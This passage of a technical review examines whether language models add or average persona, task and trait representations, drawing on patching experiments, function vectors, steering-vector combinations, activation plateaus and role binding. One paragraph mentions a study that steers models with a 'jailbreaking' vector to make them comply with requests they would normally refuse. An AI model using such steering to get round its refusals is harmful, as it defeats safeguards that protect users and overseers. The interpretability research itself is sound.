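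Xu does not report the obvious control for the KL scores, which is to patch in a deliberately wrong state, such as the baseline state or the task-only state. If that also gave a divergence near 0.0004, the layer-6 result would not be evidence of addition. Without this control, the rise in divergence with depth is also ambiguous. A later patch leaves fewer layers in which the model can correct an error, so divergence could rise even if the prediction is no worse at those depths.

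A second experiment does include such a control. Xu had the model write 80 tokens for each of 24 persona-task pairs and looked for words that suit the persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer.

| Condition | Outputs with a persona marker | Distinct markers per output |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no patch | 66.7% | 1.21 |
| Sum rule's state patched in at layer 14 | 58.3% | 0.92 |
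| Persona's shift subtracted at layer 14 | 62.5% | 0.96 |
| Prompt without a persona | 4.2% | 0.08 |

Markers were at least as common after the persona's shift was removed as under the additive patch, with a difference of only one output. Their survival under the additive patch therefore can't be evidence that the additive state carries the persona correctly, though Xu presents this check as confirmation in the abstract. Xu explains the subtraction result by saying that the model keeps reading the persona's text through attention, but that would explain the additive result equally well.

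In the last experiment, Xu replaced the persona's text with "a thoughtful person", kept the task, and measured how far the model's predictions were from those under the full prompt. The median divergence was 3.05. Patching in the stored additive state at layer 14 reduced it only to 2.84. Patching at more layers didn't help much, with a divergence of 2.81 for three layers and 3.04 for seven.

The real hidden state from the full prompt did little better, at 2.64, so even a perfect prediction at this site would have closed only about 13% of the gap. This supports the suspicion that the site carries little of the persona's influence. The rest of that influence presumably reaches the answer through the many positions of the persona's text.

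This failed replacement also gives a better test of the sum rule than the low divergences do, because it shows how much the real state can reduce the divergence at this site. The prompt with the filler persona is the task-only prompt, so patching in the additive state amounts to adding the persona's shift to the state already there. That shift reduced the divergence by 0.21, only about half the 0.41 reduction from the real state. This comparison is rough because it uses differences between medians at one layer.

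### How researchers extract a function vector

A few-shot prompt shows the model a task through several input-output pairs, such as countries with their capitals, and ends with a new input. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of extracting the task from such a prompt. A task vector is the hidden state at the prompt's last token, while a function vector comes from a small set of attention heads with a causal role in the task.

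Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, used an established procedure to find the function-vector heads. They recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 20 of 208 heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer. A prompt's function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs at its last token.

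To test such a vector, they added it to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model performed the task. They tried a range of layers and multipliers (from 1 to 25 for Gemma-2-2B) and kept the best accuracy. This test is nearly useless for telling a sum from a mean, because the choice of multiplier can make up the difference in length between them.

### Rebuilding the vector from single examples

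Wang and colleagues next asked whether a prompt's function vector is a combination of vectors from its individual examples. To get the vector for one example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples, so it could attend only to that example and the new input. They then fitted one weight for each position in the list of examples, using the same weights for all prompts in a batch.

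On Gemma-2-2B, the rebuilt vectors closely matched the real ones, with a mean cosine of at least 0.925, and explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting a rebuilt vector also recovered most of the full vector's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 examples per prompt, the rebuilt vectors explained 69% to 90% of the variance and reached 82% to 112% of the full vectors' accuracy.

The fitted weights are more informative than the quality of the fit. The table shows some of the weights for prompts with five examples, along with each rule's predictions. "In isolation" means that the experimenters also prevented the model from using one example while processing another.

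| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sum rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Capitals, in isolation | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Capitals, in context | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| Capitalization, in isolation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 1.15 |
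| Capitalization, in context | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.09 | 1.09 |

Although the study's title and abstract speak of adding up, these look like the weights of an uneven average. Over all ten tasks, with and without context, the totals range from 1.08 to 1.28, nowhere near the 5 that the sum rule requires. Wang and colleagues call the weights "normalized" without explaining the term, so their exact totals need some caution. (Two of the twenty sets of weights are also identical to four decimal places, which is probably a copying slip.)

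An attention head should produce a total slightly above 1 here. When the last token can attend only to one example and the new input, softmax gives that example all the attention that the new input doesn't receive. If the new input receives 15% as much attention as an example and contributes nothing to the head's output, the earlier formula predicts five weights that total 1.12.

However, the total could be near 1 simply because these are raw vectors, not effects measured from a baseline, and vectors for the same task have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues showed this similarity by rebuilding each prompt's vector from the wrong prompts' examples, which still gave cosines of about 0.80 to 0.85.

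A part shared by all the examples can make addition look like averaging. Suppose, for illustration, that each example's vector consists of a shared task vector of length 1 and an individual part of length 0.25, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The prompt's vector contains the shared part once plus the sum of the five individual parts, so everything specific to an example adds exactly. The best equal weights still total 1.05, with a cosine of 0.92 for the right examples and 0.87 for the wrong ones. These figures are fairly close to the real results, so the fitted totals alone don't establish averaging. An experimenter could tell whether the effects are averaged by subtracting the task's average vector from everything before fitting.

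*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that task vectors from different prompts for the same task become more alike as the number of examples in each prompt grows. Summing the parts specific to each example would make the vectors differ more as examples are added, whereas averaging those parts would make the vectors differ less. The result is therefore some evidence for averaging, though the vectors would also become more alike if the model recognized the task with more confidence.

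The same study found that vectors for different tasks move further apart as examples accumulate. An average that includes a starting state, like the initial impression in the psychologists' models, predicts this because each new example reduces the starting state's share. The plain mean rule doesn't, since the average of ten equally clear examples should be no further from the baseline than one of them.

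Even if the combination is an average, neither way of computing the vectors predicts an ordinary five-example prompt from five ordinary one-example prompts, which is what the mean rule is meant to do. When the examples are in context, each one's vector also reflects the examples before it, so it isn't the effect of that example alone. Isolating the examples fixes this, but the full vector then comes from a model that can't connect them.

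### How context changes an example's weight

Wang and colleagues also wrote prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. If the task is to give a verb's past tense, "let → let" fits both that task and plain copying, while "make → made" fits only the past tense.

In ten-example prompts for this task, the three unambiguous examples received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention when the examples couldn't read each other, which is close to an equal share. They received 61% in the normal model, where the examples can read each other. The fitted weights for the capitalization task in the table change in the same way. The two unambiguous examples, the second and fourth, have 53% of the total weight when the examples can't read each other and 92% when they can.

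For ordinary tasks, context had almost the opposite effect. In isolation, later examples attracted more attention than earlier ones, but context evened this out. With ten country-capital pairs, the average position of the attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, and equal weights would give 5.5. The mean rule therefore describes these heads' attention quite accurately for a list of ten clear examples.

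The fitted weights for clear examples are less even than the attention, as the row for capitals in context shows. Part of this unevenness may be noise, because a fit can't easily divide the credit between nearly parallel vectors. The same problem may explain the small negative weights, which a true average can't have.

Context could improve a function vector by changing which examples the heads attend to or what they read from each one. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by running the model with the attention pattern from one condition and the contents from the other. On ambiguous prompts, the attention pattern contributed noticeably in 146 of 180 settings, and the contents in 56. The best simple account is therefore a weighted average whose weights depend on the whole prompt. For example, the weight of "let → let" depends on whether a neighbouring example is clearer, so it can't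 be determined by measuring that example alone.

Combining examples into a single vector can also lose information that the task requires. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector works like one artificial example, whose input is a weighted combination of the real inputs and whose output is the same combination of the real outputs. If a task turns $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $a$, equal weights produce an artificial example that turns $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$, which no longer shows which input goes with which output. The study predicted that a single vector would fail on tasks that depend on many separate pairings, and confirmed this in practical language models. Injecting several vectors worked better than injecting one on a range of tasks.

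The same study's theory doesn't support equal weights. It proves that, in a simplified transformer without softmax, the best arrangement combines the examples differently at different positions in the prompt. An equal-weight mean at every position would make the combinations identical. The simplified model lacks softmax's division by a total, so the proof may not apply to real models.

### Prompts that mix two tasks

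Averaging makes more sense when the examples come from different tasks. If half the examples show a number translated into German and half show one translated into Italian, the model can't do both in its next token, so it can reasonably split its probability between them. In the income experiments, people likewise averaged over different members of a group.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that models split their probability between tasks when a prompt contains examples of several. One prompt mixed sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each. Llama-3 70B gave about 52% of its probability to one kind of answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the others. The split existed only for the first token, because the model usually continued with a single task after writing it.

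They also extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B and plotted them in two dimensions. Prompts that mixed two tasks gave vectors near the line between the two single-task vectors, and an even mix of three tasks gave vectors near the middle of the triangle. This was an early sign that models average tasks internally, though the plot doesn't show any part of a mixed vector that lies outside its plane.

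A result at the midpoint may not distinguish averaging from addition. Suppose each German example shifts the state by $a$, each Italian example shifts it by $b$, and the shifts add. Ten German examples give $10a$, ten Italian examples give $10b$, and five of each give $5a + 5b$, which is halfway between them. Averaging and addition therefore both predict the midpoint for an even mix if the total number of examples stays fixed. A better comparison would add ten Italian examples to ten German ones. Addition would then predict $10a + 10b$, while averaging would still predict $5a + 5b$.

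Xiong and colleagues also patched weighted averages of two task vectors into the model, which then gave probability to both tasks' answers. But compared with real mixed prompts, the patched model gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and its split between the two tasks followed the chosen weights less closely. They concluded that weighted averages are enough to produce the effect but don't fully explain it.

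### Averaging over possible tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a more exact account of the weights. They trained small transformers on sequences from a few hidden tasks. One experiment used rolls of a biased die, with a different bias for each task. They found that the hidden state was close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

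Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ sum to 1 and closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far.

This is an average over possible tasks, not over examples, which matters for the rules. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, so each starts with a weight of 0.5, and two examples both favour the first task. An example's effect is how much it changes the first task's weight.

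| Odds for the first task after one example | Effect of one | Effect of both | Both, as a fraction of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.74 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.51 |

A model of this kind follows the sum rule when each example is weak evidence, and comes close to the mean rule when a single example is almost conclusive. This is because evidence adds in log-odds, but the weights are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. An experiment with capital cities, where one example makes the task fairly clear, could therefore appear to show averaging, while an experiment with subtle examples could show addition in the same model.

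An intervention supports the account in the small models. Yan, Yang and Zhong replaced the weights with randomly chosen ones, and the outputs moved towards the mixture of predictions given by the new weights. In the die experiment, the KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

For large models, the researchers have only observations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements from one persona and fitted the hidden state as a weighted combination of three personas' vectors. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with all 128. They forced the weights to total 1, so that total isn't a finding. Each prompt contained statements from only one persona, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt combines two.

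The formula also assumes that the task's part and the current token's part add. They did in the die experiment, where interactions accounted for at most 1.3% of the differences between averages at any layer. But in another experiment, where the task changed how the next token depended on the current one, that share grew to 42% and 51% in the last two layers. The model must eventually apply the task to the token, and the result isn't the sum of their vectors.

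### Two-step tasks

In a two-step task, the second operation needs the result of the first. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a word's antonym and then capitalizing it. For the input "fast", the antonym task alone gives "slow" and the capitalization task alone gives "Fast". A model that averaged the two tasks, as in a mixed prompt, would split its probability between those answers. The correct answer is "Slow", which neither task gives by itself.

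Adding the effects fails too, as an arithmetic example shows. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes the task of adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. For 699, the correct answer is 1,418. Applied separately to 699, adding 10 has an effect of 10 and doubling has an effect of 699. The sum rule predicts 1,408 and the mean rule 1,053.5. The sum rule's answer would be correct if the doubling came first. Both rules give the same answer whichever operation comes first, so neither can be right for both orders.

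These results come from the model's answers, and a hidden state could still hold the two instructions as a sum before the model carries them out. Yang and colleagues tested whether the hidden state from a two-step prompt contains each step. They averaged the hidden states from many such prompts, patched the average into prompts for one step with no examples, and scored the improvement. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the patch worked as well as five examples of that step.

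| Two-step task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalize | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then translate to Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item in a list, then country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item in a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average over six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66, so the states carry reusable information about both steps, but very unevenly. An equal-weight combination wouldn't easily explain why one step transfers almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. Yang and colleagues also chose the best layer separately for each step, so high scores for both wouldn't show that both are present at the same layer.

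Their other experiments suggest that the model performs the steps in sequence. When they blocked attention to the examples from a fairly early layer onwards, the model often gave the intermediate answer, such as "slow", but when the block started at a later layer, it gave the final answer. They also converted the hidden states at each layer into token predictions, as though that layer were the last. The intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. A measurement at only one layer would miss this order, and could show one step dominating or both present, depending on the layer.

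Not every two-step task works this way. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the same kind of decoding on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even though the model could do both steps separately and got the final answer right.

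To explain the difference, they tried to predict each task's answers by adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input. The better this worked for a task, the less trace the model showed of the intermediate answer ($r^2$ = 0.65). Where it worked well, the model seems to have learned the whole two-step relation as a single added vector, which can't be found by measuring the two steps separately.

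A model's ability to do each step of a task is also a poor guide to whether it can do the whole task. Across the 18 tasks, how often the 3-billion-parameter model could do every step did not correlate with how often it could also do the full task. When it got every step right, it still failed the full task in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a smaller set of tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 18% for o4-mini, a 2025 model that can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

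## What happens when two vectors are combined by hand?

Unlike a composite prompt, a hand-made combination of steering vectors tests only how the later layers respond. It can show what those layers would do with an average, but not whether a model averages the persona and the task in a prompt.

### Adding, averaging and rescaling

Suppose two steering vectors, $a$ and $b$, are at right angles and each have length 1. An experimenter could add both at full strength, add their mean, or add their sum after rescaling it to a fixed length.

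| Added to the hidden state | Strength of each vector | Total length | Joint effect if the later layers respond linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 1 | 1.41 | Sum of the single effects |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)$ | 0.5 | 0.71 | Mean of the single effects |
| $a + b$, rescaled to length 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 times the sum |

If an experimenter adds the mean of two vectors and the output changes by the mean of their single effects, that is evidence that the later layers respond linearly, not that the model averages. Evidence of averaging would require the full-strength sum of the vectors to change the output by only the mean of their single effects.

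Rescaling is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the angle between the vectors. Like the model's own normalization, it can amount to averaging or to plain addition.

The vectors may also differ in length. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the lengths of trait vectors (steering vectors for traits such as warmth or formality) vary substantially between layers, and that the longest at one layer may not be the longest at another. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and $a$ is three times as long, their sum has a cosine of 0.95 with $a$ and only 0.32 with $b$. Averaging or rescaling the sum doesn't correct this imbalance, but setting both vectors to the same length before adding them does. Vectors of equal length can still differ in how much they change behaviour.

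### Do added trait vectors have added effects?

*PERSONA*, the study that produced the exact sum on a carelessness score, computes a vector for each of ten personality traits from the difference between a model's activations when a prompt elicits the trait and when a prompt suppresses it. It adds the vectors at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a second model scores the answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

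One experiment keeps the Outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varies the strength of the Compassionate vector. Outgoing alone raises the extraversion score from 45.4 to 85.0, and adding Compassionate at a strength of 1 gives 85.6. If the later layers averaged the two effects, adding a vector with little effect on extraversion would have lowered the score to about 65. This result is therefore clear evidence against the mean rule. It doesn't distinguish the sum rule from the stronger-part rule, because no test with a nearly neutral component can.

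The agreeableness scores are more complicated. The table combines this experiment with *PERSONA*'s separate measurements of single vectors, and shows changes from the unsteered score of 90.8. The outgoing vector alone changes the score by 0.2.

| Strength of Compassionate | Its effect alone | Sum rule | Mean rule | Observed with Outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −19.0 | −18.8 | −9.4 | −5.5 |
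| +1 | +5.1 | +5.3 | +2.7 | +5.4 |
| +2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +3.3 | +7.6 |

When the experiment adds compassion, the sum rule predicts the result well, though the scores are close to their maximum of 100. When it subtracts compassion, the score falls by less than a third of what the sum rule predicts. That score's confidence interval is ±1.3 points, so noise in the combined runs can't explain the gap. *PERSONA* presents the experiment as evidence that the traits are independent, but if both sets of measurements used the same questions, the Outgoing vector prevented most of the loss of compassion.

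*PERSONA* also tests vector arithmetic with an adapted personality questionnaire. Adding the Outgoing and Compassionate vectors raises both extraversion and agreeableness scores, while subtracting Compassionate from Outgoing keeps extraversion high and lowers agreeableness. The scores move in the expected directions, but these results don't show whether the effects are the predicted size.

Adding a vector to itself is a simpler test of size. Under the sum rule, two copies should have twice the effect of one.

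| Trait | No vector | One copy | Two copies | Effect of two / effect of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 1.15 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 1.32 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 2.02 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 2.57 |

Solitary follows the sum rule almost exactly. Careless looks like averaging only because one copy already brings the score close to its maximum. The second copy of Nervous has a larger effect than the first. An S-shaped response, in which the score rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, would explain all four results. Whether effects on a judged score appear to add therefore depends partly on how strong the vectors already are.

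The closest comparable test with prompts has the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues mixed cues about a user's identity and compared the resulting shift in behaviour with the sum of the shifts from each kind of cue alone. The fitted slopes were 0.39 to 0.49 in three models, and 68% to 85% of samples fell below the additive prediction. These results are consistent with averaging, but they don't rule out addition, because the shifts are distances, and the distance for mixed cues can be smaller than the sum of the single-cue distances even when the underlying vectors add. Random variation between answers also increases each distance, so it is counted twice in the sum but only once in the mixed shift. A separate test with a signed measure found almost no interaction, which fits addition, but the interaction would also be close to zero if the single effects on that measure were small.

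### Combining writing styles

Trait scores can also fall because steering has damaged the text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone. They first tuned each vector's strength alone, choosing between layers 16 and 20, and then compared several ways of combining two vectors. A judge model scored the traits and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100.

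| Method | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at a time | About 76 | – | About 72 | – |
| Sum after removing overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
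| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method produced much weaker traits than applying one vector at a time. If each vector affected only its own trait, the sum rule would predict no loss. But Subbiah and colleagues count coherence below 75 as a failure, and the first three methods score well below that. The lower trait scores for those three may therefore come from incoherent text instead of averaging.

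The last two methods are closer to addition than you would expect from their names. Subbiah and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1, averaged them, and multiplied the result by about twice the average length of a steering vector at that layer. For two traits, the doubling cancels the division by two, so the result is the sum of two vectors of average length. With four traits and the same multiplier, each vector has half that length. This probably explains why trait expression fell and coherence rose as they added traits.

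Comparing the sum with the mean of the tuned vectors is fairer, because averaging halves each vector's strength. Using the mean instead of the sum reduced the trait scores by only 1 to 4 points and raised coherence by 9 to 11. These figures are averages over all pairs, and they understate the difference because the two methods differed only for pairs whose traits shared a tuned layer. For the other pairs, both methods applied each vector at its own layer.

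Applying vectors at separate layers worked better in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), which combined vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (making a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). Across four models, combining two vectors could succeed when each was added at its own best layer, which was earlier for language than for the other two attributes. The writing-style study used layers at most a few apart, and when two traits had the same tuned layer, it moved the second vector down by only one. Those layers may have been too close together for a fair test, though the studies also differ in their traits and vector strengths.

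### Removing the overlap between trait vectors

If two trait vectors point in partly similar directions, adding one also adds some of the other. The usual remedy, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, subtracts from $b$ the part that lies along $a$:

$$b_\perp = b - \frac{b \cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* measured how much trait vectors overlap, using three sets of traits in three families of models. Its measure was effective rank, which indicates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. Two sets based on psychological frameworks were nearly orthogonal, with effective ranks at 97% to 99% of the maximum, while an informal collection reached 85%. Orthogonalizing the vectors removed the geometric overlap but barely changed the models' behaviour.

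That result is less surprising when the overlap is small. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, orthogonalizing $b$ against $a$ leaves it with 95% of its length and a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction. The total strength along $a$ falls from 1.3 to 1, which may not matter if the response to $a$ has already leveled off.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still interact in later layers. *PERSONA* describes its trait vectors as approximately orthogonal, yet subtracting compassion had a much smaller effect when the Outgoing vector was present. The best direction for two traits together may also lie partly outside the plane of their vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* notes that most studies choose a combination rule and then check whether it works, so they can't find such a direction.

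### Averaging two hidden states into one

An experimenter can also average whole hidden states, which gives exactly the state that the mean rule predicts for the composite.

Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, turned hidden states into pictures using models that generate both text and images. They took the hidden state of one word in a question, adjusted it to suit another layer, and used it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". When the question asked about the biggest land animal, the hidden state of the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although the question didn't contain the word "elephant".

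Braun and colleagues also extended the method to two hidden states in one request. Such a test can give each state its own word slot or average the two into one slot. If the states have separate slots, the image generator receives both intact, and attention determines how much each contributes. If they share a slot, the generator receives only the mixture. The adjustment step sets a state's distance from the layer's average to a fixed value, so the mean and the sum of two centered states would produce the same input. The pictures could show whether both concepts were still present after mixing, but not whether the states had been averaged or added.

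The right comparison for combined states is the success rate for single states. In calibration tests, all 12 common nouns appeared correctly in every model, but unnamed concepts like the elephant appeared in only 33% of test questions, averaged over three models. If two such concepts each appeared 33% of the time independently, both would appear in only 11% of pictures, even if combining their states did no harm.

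In text-only models, an average of two states may not produce an average output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's hidden state to another's, at the last token after the first layer:

$$h(t) = h_A + t\,(h_B - h_A)$$

At $t = 0.5$, the combined state is the mean of the states for prompts $A$ and $B$. When the prompts were similar, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance between the final hidden state and the one for prompt $A$ grew almost in proportion to $t$. When the last word changed what should come next, the final hidden state barely moved at first as $t$ increased, then jumped, then barely moved again. The mean of two such states could therefore produce nearly the same output as $A$ alone or $B$ alone, depending on which side of the jump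 it falls.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Two vectors that combine smoothly in a small model may therefore not combine smoothly in a large one.

### Activation plateaus

The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. As in the flat region of a single ReLU unit, an added vector has little or no visible effect on a plateau until it is large enough to cross a boundary.

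Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the boundary lies for mixtures of two directions. In simplified form, let $x_A$ be the size of the change along $A$, divided by the size that $A$ alone needs to cross the boundary, and define $x_B$ in the same way. Their model puts the boundary at

$$x_A^{\,p} + x_B^{\,p} = 1$$

With $p = 1$, half of each direction's individual threshold would be enough. With $p = 2$ and equal thresholds, only the total length of the change matters. As $p$ grows, the directions act more independently, so a change along one does less to reduce the change needed along the other.

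For example, suppose that $p = 2.3$, close to the value they found for meaningful directions, and that $A$ and $B$ each need a change of size 10 to cross the boundary alone. An experimenter has a vector of size 8 for each.

| Added vector | Size along $A$ | Size along $B$ | $x_A^{\,p} + x_B^{\,p}$ | Crosses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 8 | 0 | 0.60 | No |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | No |
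| Sum | 8 | 8 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 0.24 | No |
| Sum rescaled to size 8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.54 | No |

Neither vector has much effect alone, so both the mean rule and the sum rule predict little effect from the pair. But the full-strength sum crosses the boundary. The other two combinations don't, so an experimenter who tried only those would conclude that the pair has no effect.

### Mixtures and error correction

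Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wanted to know whether models respond more to meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so each active feature creates a little noise along others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress that noise while still responding to real features. They call this feature-specific error correction. If models do it, $p$ should be above 2.

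They computed directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and programming languages from matched prompts. They then turned a hidden state towards each direction, or towards a mixture of two, without changing its length, and recorded how far they had to turn it before a late layer responded clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ over 318 pairs of concept directions was 2.30, compared with medians between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control, including random directions.

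The difference was consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than either direction alone to cross the boundary. The exponent for concept directions also stayed above 2 in five other models and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors without preserving length. In a toy network with known features, they found values of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as they rotated the test directions away from the true features. The values for language models may be underestimates, since researchers know those models' features only approximately. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from a kind of learned robustness other than error correction.

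The controls also show a problem with rescaled mixtures. If $p$ is 2 and the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a mixture rescaled to a fixed length produces the same size of response as either direction alone. This is also the mean of the two single responses, so fixing the length would make the effects of two random directions appear to average.

### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers worked about as well on hidden states scaled to length 1 as on the original states, but those given only the length performed near chance. The information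 about these concepts is therefore mainly in the direction.

They then steered towards a concept by rotating every hidden state until it had a chosen cosine with the concept's direction. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the states by 20% reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. A mixture could therefore express both concepts and still produce poor text if the experimenter keeps its length fixed.

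Length doesn't always matter this much. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every state, restoring each state's original length afterwards made little difference. They suggest that length matters under strong steering because the concept takes up capacity that the model needs for other information.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested single concepts, but the geometry shows why combinations could be worse. The squared cosines between a state and a set of perpendicular directions can't total more than 1. If one concept has a cosine of 0.7, everything else in the state can still have a combined cosine of 0.71. If two concepts each have 0.7, the rest falls to 0.14. With four concepts at 0.5 each, the state would contain nothing from the rest of the context. This could partly explain why most of the methods Subbiah and colleagues tested expressed the traits weakly or not at all when combining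 four.

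## When does a combination depart from any average or sum of its parts?

When a pair's effect is only half the sum of its parts' effects, smaller weights can correct the prediction. For some combinations, no fixed weights would predict the effect, because it depends on something that none of the parts has alone, such as which word is the subject of the sentence. Some of these cases are additive if the experimenter divides the input into different parts.

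### Word order

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words in a different order, as do "law school" and "school law". Suppose an experimenter measures each word on its own and finds an effect of $(2, 1)$ for "dog" and $(1, 3)$ for "man". (We can leave out "bites" because it has the same role in both sentences.) The sum rule predicts $(3, 4)$ for both sentences and the mean rule predicts $(1.5, 2)$, so a model that followed either rule couldn't distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog.

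One solution is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each word has a vector $f$, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r$. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a grid that contains every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. The representation of a sentence is the sum of these grids, one for each word in its role. With $r = (1, 0)$ for the subject and $r = (1, 1)$ for the object, the two sentences become

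$$\text{dog bites man:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{man bites dog:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In both cases, the first column is the plain sum of the words, $(3, 4)$, and the second column is the object. Subtracting the second from the first gives the subject, so later layers could recover both words with a linear operation.

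This representation is still a sum, but its parts are "dog as subject" and "man as object" instead of "dog" and "man". An experimenter would find additive effects by comparing "dog bites someone" with "someone bites someone", but not by presenting "dog" alone. Binding words to roles fits the mean rule as well as the sum rule, because averaging the two grids instead of adding them would only halve every number in the result.

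In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe a simpler version that represents the pair $(x, y)$ as $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. They point out that attention does something similar, since each head multiplies its input by its own matrix.

A model could also store a separate vector for every word in every role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this takes too many vectors. Their test sentences use 77 occupations, each of which can be subject or object, and 5 verbs. Separate storage would need 159 vectors, while binding needs 82 for the words and 3 for the roles. The gap grows quickly with more words and roles, because separate storage multiplies the number of words by the number of roles, while binding adds them.

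### Do real models bind words to roles?

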